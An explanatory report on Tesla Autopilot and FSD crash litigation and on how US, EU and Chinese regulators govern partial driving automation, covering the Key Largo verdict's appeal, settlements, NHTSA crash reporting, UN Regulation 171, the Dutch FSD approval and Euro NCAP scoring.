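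Tesla had asked Judge Bloom for a judgment in its favour or a new trial. It argued that the jury should not have heard about Musk's predictions, other Autopilot crashes, or how Tesla had handled the car's data. The plaintiffs had accused the company of a cover-up. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla told the court it had failed to produce the evidence sooner by mistake, not deliberately.

The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the verdict. Florida requires "clear and convincing evidence" of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which its courts compare to manslaughter. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in Tesla v. Banner, the lawsuit over the Delray Beach crash, which happened less than two months before the one in Key Largo. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business group supporting Tesla, considers the facts materially similar because,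 in its view, Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had tried to reduce misuse. One difference is that McGee's car had recorded 23 strikeouts, which the plaintiffs could present as evidence that Tesla had a record of his misuse and did too little about it.

Florida also generally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages. The cap would be $387 million if the court uses the full $129 million in compensatory damages, well above the jury's punitive award, but about $128 million if it uses only Tesla's share, well below the award. Tesla argues for the smaller figure. It also argues that the US Constitution limits the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in this case to one-to-one.

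| If the appeals court | Tesla would owe |
|---|---|
| Upholds the whole verdict | $242.6 million |
| Caps punitive damages at three times Tesla's share | $170.3 million |
| Limits punitive damages to the same amount as Tesla's share | $85.1 million |
| Removes punitive damages only | $42.6 million |
| Enters judgment for Tesla | Nothing |

These totals assume that the court leaves the compensatory damages unchanged. Tesla also called those damages excessive, pointing out that the jury awarded Angulo $70 million when the plaintiffs had asked for $54 million.

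The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment against Tesla or at least cap the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The appeal was pending in July 2026, and no decision appears to be public as of early December.

### Two California juries that cleared Tesla

The Key Largo verdict was the first from a federal jury over a fatal Autopilot crash, but Tesla had already won two trials in California state courts in 2023. In April, a Los Angeles jury awarded nothing to a woman whose Model S had swerved into a kerb on a city street with Autopilot on. Jurors said afterwards that Tesla had clearly warned drivers that the car did not drive itself.

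In October, a jury in Riverside County considered a crash in which a Model 3 left a highway and hit a tree, killing the driver and injuring his two passengers. The driver had been drinking, and Tesla disputed whether Autopilot was on. The jury found, by nine votes to three, that the car had no manufacturing defect, meaning a fault that makes a car differ from its intended design. A car without such a defect can still have a dangerous design. In Benavides, Judge Bloom had dismissed the manufacturing claim, so the jury considered Autopilot's design and Tesla's warnings instead.

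Whether the victim was the driver also matters. Marquette Law School Faculty Blog's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the driver. A driver who is 67% at fault recovers nothing in most states, while a bystander who is not at fault can still collect from Tesla.

This rule does not explain Tesla's wins in California, where a driver can recover some damages even when mostly at fault. A driver there who was 67% at fault and lost $10 million could still collect $3.3 million. The California juries did not hold Tesla liable at all, so they had no fault to divide. Jurors may find it easier to blame a driver who is asking for money than to deny an injured bystander any compensation, but three trials with different evidence can't establish that.

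### Settlements and the Mendoza ruling

Tesla settled two prominent cases in 2026, including the lawsuit against Tesla and the driver over the pedestrian death in Arizona. The terms of the Arizona settlement are confidential, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026), so the public doesn't know what Tesla or the driver paid, if anything.

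The other case concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, whose 2014 Model S hit a fire truck on Interstate 680 in California at about 4 a.m. on 18 February 2023. The truck was parked across the lanes with its emergency lights flashing to protect the scene of an earlier crash. Mendoza died, and his brother suffered serious injuries. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Its Autopilot Fire Truck Case* reports that Autopilot had been on for about 12 minutes and that Mendoza had generally kept contact with the wheel. A jury might have had to decide how much blame belongs to a driver who satisfies the car's attention check but still doesn't react. Tesla settled less than two months before the trial was due to start on 26 October 2026.

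The family argued that Tesla misled Mendoza about what Autopilot could do. In May 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let that claim proceed, calling the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading" in *Mendoza v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). Tesla had asked for judgment before any evidence was heard, so the judge considered only whether the family's allegations, including that Tesla's own employees had concerns about the name, could support a claim if true. He did not find that the name had misled anyone. By contrast, the judge in California's licensing case over Tesla's advertising ruled after a full hearing.

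Chhabria also thought some of Musk's statements could support a fraud claim, including his 2016 remark that autonomous driving was "basically a solved problem". Even predictions could count, because buyers might reasonably assume that the head of a car company had special knowledge. But the name was the only statement the family had specifically said Mendoza relied on. To use any other at trial, they would have needed evidence that he relied on it too. The judge dismissed a separate claim that Tesla had concealed facts but allowed the family to amend it.

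The settlement means that no judge or jury will test these allegations or decide what caused the crash. A settlement is a contract in which the plaintiff drops the claim, usually for money, and the defendant normally admits nothing. Federal rules of evidence also generally prevent people in other lawsuits from using a settlement to prove that the claim it resolved was valid.

A company can have good reason to settle even if it expects to win. Tesla rejected a $60 million settlement offer before the Benavides trial, according to Fortune. If it had thought it had a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of a $243 million verdict, its expected loss at trial would have been about $73 million, so settling would have been cheaper on average. But a company may also settle because it knows its case is weak, and outsiders usually can't tell which reason applies.

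Settlements also make the few jury verdicts a poor guide to Autopilot cases in general. Tesla settled the Mountain View case on the eve of trial, according to *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* on the Marquette Law School Faculty Blog. If Tesla tends to settle the cases it is most likely to lose, the remaining trials will make its legal position look stronger than it is.

### Criminal charges against drivers

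Drivers can still face prosecution for crashes that happen with automation on. In December 2019 a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt, and received probation in 2023. The driver in the Katy crash, who had overridden FSD, also faces a manslaughter charge.

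A criminal court decides whether the driver's own conduct was a crime, without dividing fault by percentage. Because more than one party can be responsible for the same death, a driver's conviction doesn't show that the car's design was sound, and a verdict against Tesla would not by itself clear the driver.

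## What regulators have required

A court can make Tesla pay for a crash only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Regulators can set rules for every car in advance, or wait for signs of a defect and then press for a recall. The United States mostly takes the second approach, while the European Union requires approval before sale. China adds tight control over advertising and software updates.

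### The United States: makers certify their own cars

No American agency approves a new model before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards. No federal standard covers driver monitoring in Level 2 cars, so a maker may legally sell one without a cabin camera and choose its own time limit for warnings. The NTSB asked NHTSA for such a standard in 2020.

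On 3 June 2026, NHTSA published 14 rules removing obsolete text from its safety standards on matters such as roof strength, according to the law firm Covington (2026). This did not weaken any requirements for monitoring drivers, because the standards contained none.

NHTSA also rates new cars for buyers through its New Car Assessment Program. The program's new driver-assistance benchmark covers four features that help a person who is driving: automatic braking for pedestrians, lane-keeping assistance, blind-spot warning and blind-spot intervention, which moves the car away from a vehicle the driver has missed. NHTSA does not test how the car monitors its driver while partial automation is on, or how soon it warns one who looks away, so a car could pass all four tests and still let its driver stop watching the road.

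Since 2023, California law has barred manufacturers and dealers from naming or marketing a partial automation feature in a way that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. They must also give buyers a notice explaining the feature's functions and limits. The law does not require driver monitoring. The state's licensing case against Tesla began before the law took effect and rested on older advertising rules.

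### What makers must report

The Standing General Order obliges the companies NHTSA has named in it to report certain crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A maker must report a Level 2 crash on a public road in the United States if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and if at least one of these things happened:

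- somebody died
- somebody went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other "vulnerable road user"
- an airbag deployed in any of the vehicles involved

The maker must report the crash within five calendar days of receiving notice of it. A news report or a customer's unverified complaint counts as notice, so the maker cannot wait for its own data. "Engaged" includes a failed attempt to switch the system on, so crashes in which the driver wrongly thought the car was steering also count.

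The 2025 amendment narrowed the order for Level 2 cars, so makers no longer have to report a crash merely because a vehicle needed towing. If a driver cancels Autosteer by accident and the car slides into a ditch, NHTSA may never learn of the crash unless an airbag deploys or someone goes to hospital. Many of the steering-override crashes in the Autopilot investigation involved a single car leaving the road, so NHTSA may lose some of the evidence on mode confusion.

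The public records do not distinguish Autopilot from FSD because the order lets manufacturers ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would most need these items to judge whether a driver had relied on the system in conditions it could not handle.

The order runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. In May 2026 NHTSA said it would keep the terms unchanged and planned to make them a permanent regulation. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) answers 14 public comments, including a proposal to drop Level 2 systems from the order. NHTSA refused because Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. It kept the 30-second window partly to allow for mode confusion.

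NHTSA also declined to collect total mileage. It said the order was an early-warning tool, not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies, and that it could request mileage during an investigation. It rejected near-miss reports as too burdensome, although they would be especially useful for studying over-reliance because most lapses of attention end without a crash. It also said marketing was outside the order's scope.

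Supporters of lighter reporting argue that paperwork slows development. NHTSA's chief counsel, Peter Simshauser, said in FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025) that the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process". In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports calls mandatory reporting essential to oversight.

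NHTSA's estimates suggest that the reporting burden for Level 2 systems is small. The agency expects 43 makers to file 3,704 initial reports a year, at about two hours each. That averages 172 hours per maker, or roughly one month of one employee's time. Tesla files far more than average, but even 2,400 reports a year would take about 4,800 hours, a year's work for two or three people.

### Europe: approval before sale

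A carmaker must obtain type approval, a national authority's certificate that a design meets the rules, before selling a car of that design in the European Union. The main rules for Level 2 systems are in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). The regulation took effect on 22 September 2024 and calls these systems driver control assistance systems.

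Its introduction warns that the better a system is, the more a driver is likely to trust it and the less they supervise it, to the point of mistaking it for full automation. Makers must therefore take effective measures against reasonably foreseeable misuse. American regulators and courts had to establish that principle case by case.

The car must monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. The table gives the latest permitted times when a driver keeps looking away at speeds above 10 km/h. A carmaker may set earlier times or skip stages. The distances assume a speed of 130 km/h.

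| Time since the driver looked away | What the car must have done | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asked the driver to look at the road | 181 m |
| 8 seconds | Strengthened the warning, with sound or vibration | 289 m |
| 13 seconds | Told the driver to take over at once | 469 m |
| 18 seconds | Begun bringing itself to a safe stop | 650 m |

When a driver lets go of the wheel, the car must remind them to hold it within five seconds, or within ten if the camera confirms that they are watching the road. If they still don't take the wheel, the car must add a sound or vibration within another ten seconds.

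The European minimum lockout is mild. The car must stop the driver from reactivating the system only after more than one of these automatic stops, and only until the car is next switched off and on. Tesla's own rule is stricter, disabling FSD for the rest of the drive after one strikeout. Under the European minimum, George McGee, the driver in the Key Largo case, would not have been locked out until he had triggered two automatic stops.

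Another weakness is that the rules let a driver reset the timer for looking away with a look at the road of just 0.2 seconds, the same minimum Ford used in BlueCruise. Makers must have a strategy for repeated short looks away, but they choose it themselves. UNECE concedes that the monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere.

Other provisions deal with problems that American investigators found after crashes:

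| Problem | What Regulation 171 requires |
|---|---|
| The system does not notice fog or glare | The maker must list the limits its system cannot detect and convince the authority that it is still safe |
| The driver turns the system off but the car keeps some automation on | The car may not switch automatically to another system that keeps controlling speed or steering |
| The driver misunderstands the system | The maker must provide free, plain information on its limits, and must not mislead customers about its capabilities or level of automation |
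| The car routinely speeds | The driver may not set a default margin above the speed limit |

Under the first rule, a European authority can require a carmaker to say which conditions its system cannot recognise before approving the car, although the maker only has to "aim" to detect such limits. NHTSA, by contrast, had to ask Tesla for this information about FSD after crashes in poor visibility.

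The duty not to mislead covers the manual and other customer material. For marketing, the introduction only advises manufacturers to avoid terms that national authorities have deemed misleading. It also states that no authority can guarantee that drivers will read or understand the information.

EU law requires new cars to have a distraction warning system, whether or not they have partial automation. The technical rules published by the Council of the EU require the system to track the driver's gaze by day and night and to turn back on every time the driver starts the car.

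### How FSD reached European roads

The original text of Regulation 171 left blank the parts on hands-off driving and on manoeuvres the car starts by itself, for later amendments to fill. The United Nations (2025) notified countries of some amendments in 2025. A further proposal from April 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let cars omit requests to hold the wheel on motorway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. FSD lets drivers take their hands off the wheel in towns as well.

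The Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, therefore used an exemption to approve FSD for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. Article 39 of the EU's approval rules lets a country approve technology for which no harmonised rules exist yet, as heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains. Ford already had an approval under the same article for hands-free motorway driving. Other countries could recognise the Dutch approval, and about a dozen had done so by early December.

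According to Electrek (2026), the evidence covered more than 400 requirements and included 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 4,500 track tests and more than 13,000 rides with customers. In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the RDW says it also collected its own data and still monitors the system. The RDW considers FSD safer than other driver-assistance systems because FSD monitors the driver strictly and continuously.

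The tests examined the car's behavior thoroughly, but they are weak evidence about crashes. The road tests covered about a million miles. Tesla reports one major collision every 5.5 million miles for FSD in the United States. At that rate, the testers should have expected about 0.2 major collisions. Customers on a demonstration ride also have no time to become complacent.

Popa reported that Tesla asked the authorities to keep its safety file confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check the rest of the evidence. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, complained that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving in Europe's cities on the basis of one national approval.

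Larger countries also had doubts, mainly about speeding and driver monitoring, and Tesla changed the product. The RDW approved a set of changes on 3 November, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. Besides the new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, the European version now has these restrictions, according to Jakobi, in *Tesla Assisted Driving*:

- The car may exceed the speed limit by at most 10%, down from 50%, and the margin returns to zero each time the car starts.
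- The driver must hold the wheel above 130 km/h.
- Warnings about inattention come earlier.

The tighter speed limit shortens the distance a supervising driver needs to stop. In a 50 km/h zone, the old margin allowed 75 km/h, while the new one allows 55 km/h. A driver who brakes hard after 1.5 seconds needs about 62 metres to stop from 75 km/h, compared with about 40 metres from 55 km/h. The hands-on rule will affect few journeys outside Germany, where parts of the motorway network have no general speed limit.

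EU-wide approval now depends on a vote scheduled for 15 December 2026, in which at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, must agree. France initially opposed the system but said on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). France also asked Tesla to monitor the system's performance there more closely. Germany's transport minister had already backed fast approval (Stan, 2026, *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). The two countries have about a third of the EU's population, so if both had voted against approval, Tesla would have needed the support of nearly all the other member states.

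The outcome of the vote is still open. Jakobi cites a European Commission letter indicating that everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. If the vote fails, the existing national approvals lapse after six months. American regulators can also force changes to cars already on the road, but they first have to build a case that the cars are defective.

### China: control over advertising and updates

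China began tightening its rules in February 2025, when the industry ministry and the market regulator issued a joint notice on approving, recalling and updating cars with driver assistance. They told makers to test such systems properly and not to exaggerate what they can do. They also supervised remote software updates more closely, so that makers could not quietly use them to deal with defects.

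Pressure increased after a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui that March, killing three people. The car had been using driver assistance until seconds before the impact. On 16 April the ministry called in about 60 company representatives. Reuters reported that the ministry barred the terms "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" from advertisements and told makers to stop testing unfinished driver-assistance software on customers. Tesla developed FSD Beta through that kind of testing in the United States.

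In September 2025 the ministry published a draft mandatory national standard for Level 2 systems, planned to take effect in January 2027. The draft required cars to monitor the driver's hands and gaze. It also set tests on tracks and public roads, so makers would have to show how their systems handle hazards as well as how they monitor the driver.

China's market regulator has also objected to relying on steering-wheel torque to monitor drivers in cars already on the road, which led to Tesla's August 2026 recall there. Claims Journal reported that Tesla began sending its FSD software to some cars in China on 4 December, and Elon Musk said he expected regulatory approval there that month.

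### Pressure without legal force

Euro NCAP cannot stop a car from going on sale, but makers advertise its ratings. It has graded assisted-driving systems since 2020, and its scoring penalises a mismatch between what a car can do and how well it keeps the driver involved. In the first round it gave each car up to 100 points for assistance, 100 for driver engagement and 100 for safety backup, which covers emergencies. It then added the backup score to the *lower* of the other two:

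total = min(assistance, engagement) + backup

Euro NCAP gave the Tesla Model 3 scores of 87 for assistance, 36 for engagement and 95 for backup. The total adds the backup score to the lower of the other two, so the car received 131 and a grade of "moderate". Better steering would not have raised the total, but raising engagement to 87 would have added 51 points. Euro NCAP marked Tesla down partly for the name "Autopilot", which no American safety standard addresses.

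The grade applies to 2020 software and does not measure crashes. But unlike NHTSA's four pass-or-fail tests, the formula gives carmakers a reason to improve driver monitoring along with automation. IIHS has tried to apply similar pressure in the United States by rating safeguards.

### Ten seconds on a phone

Suppose a driver on a motorway switches on the system, looks down at a phone for ten seconds and then looks up.

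| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the car notice? | No federal rule | Yes, by tracking gaze | Yes, under the draft standard |
| When must it warn? | The maker decides | By 5 seconds, and more strongly by 8 | The draft standard calls for warnings when gaze or hands leave the task |
| If nothing happens | The maker need not tell NHTSA | No lockout required | The maker may still have to recall cars that monitor drivers poorly |
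| If the car hits someone | The maker must report it within five days | The maker must monitor such events as part of its approval | The market regulator can investigate and press for a recall |

In Europe, a driver who looks away from the road for ten seconds gets two warnings but looks back three seconds before the car must tell them to take over. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds. Even strict rules therefore allow a dangerous lapse, though they make one this long less likely.

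In the United States, the same driver might get an earlier warning because Tesla also uses the camera to check for phones. But Tesla can change the timing in any software update.

The European rule can also miss a distracted driver if the scenario changes slightly. If the driver splits the ten seconds into four 2.5-second looks at the phone, glancing at the road in between, no single look reaches the five-second limit, so whether the car warns them depends on the manufacturer's strategy for repeated looks. Euro NCAP's ten-second cumulative limit would catch this driver. If the driver holds the phone up in front of the windscreen, as the Philadelphia driver may have done, the camera may register their eyes as on the road, and the system would never start timing the distraction.

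### Do strict rules cost lives?

If FSD prevents crashes, delaying its approval in Europe would lead to more collisions. Suppose 100,000 European owners would each drive 12,000 miles a year and use FSD for 30% of those miles, and that FSD halves the rate of major collisions from Tesla's American figure of one per 2.2 million miles. It would then prevent about 82 major collisions a year, or seven a month. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that the target for EU-wide recognition was the summer. On these assumptions, a delay until December would lead to a few dozen more major collisions.

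That estimate assumes the software causes all of FSD's adjusted advantage, which the evidence does not establish. The delay has done no harm if the advantage exists only because drivers use FSD in easier conditions, and it has prevented harm if FSD makes drivers careless enough to crash more. Tesla also used the time to reduce speeding and tighten monitoring, so Europeans would get a different product than they would have in April.

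When regulators wait for defects to appear before acting, people can die in the meantime. Tesla recalled Autopilot seven and a half years after the Williston crash, and by then NHTSA had identified 14 deaths in the kinds of crash it was investigating. Some of the remedy required no new findings, since the NTSB had already asked for better driver monitoring in 2017.

The American approach has an advantage in finding rare failures. A million-mile test programme would not reliably expose a fault that kills someone once in 100 million miles. European authorities could draw on several years of American driving before they decided, so their caution depended partly on others having taken the risk first.

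The strength of these arguments depends on the rule. Proving before sale that a system reduces deaths would take an enormous trial, and demanding that proof could delay a real benefit for years, but checking that a car warns a driver who looks down for five seconds takes minutes. NHTSA could make such a warning a minimum standard under its existing powers, let carmakers certify their own cars as they do now, and keep using crash reports and recalls to address failures that nobody foresaw.
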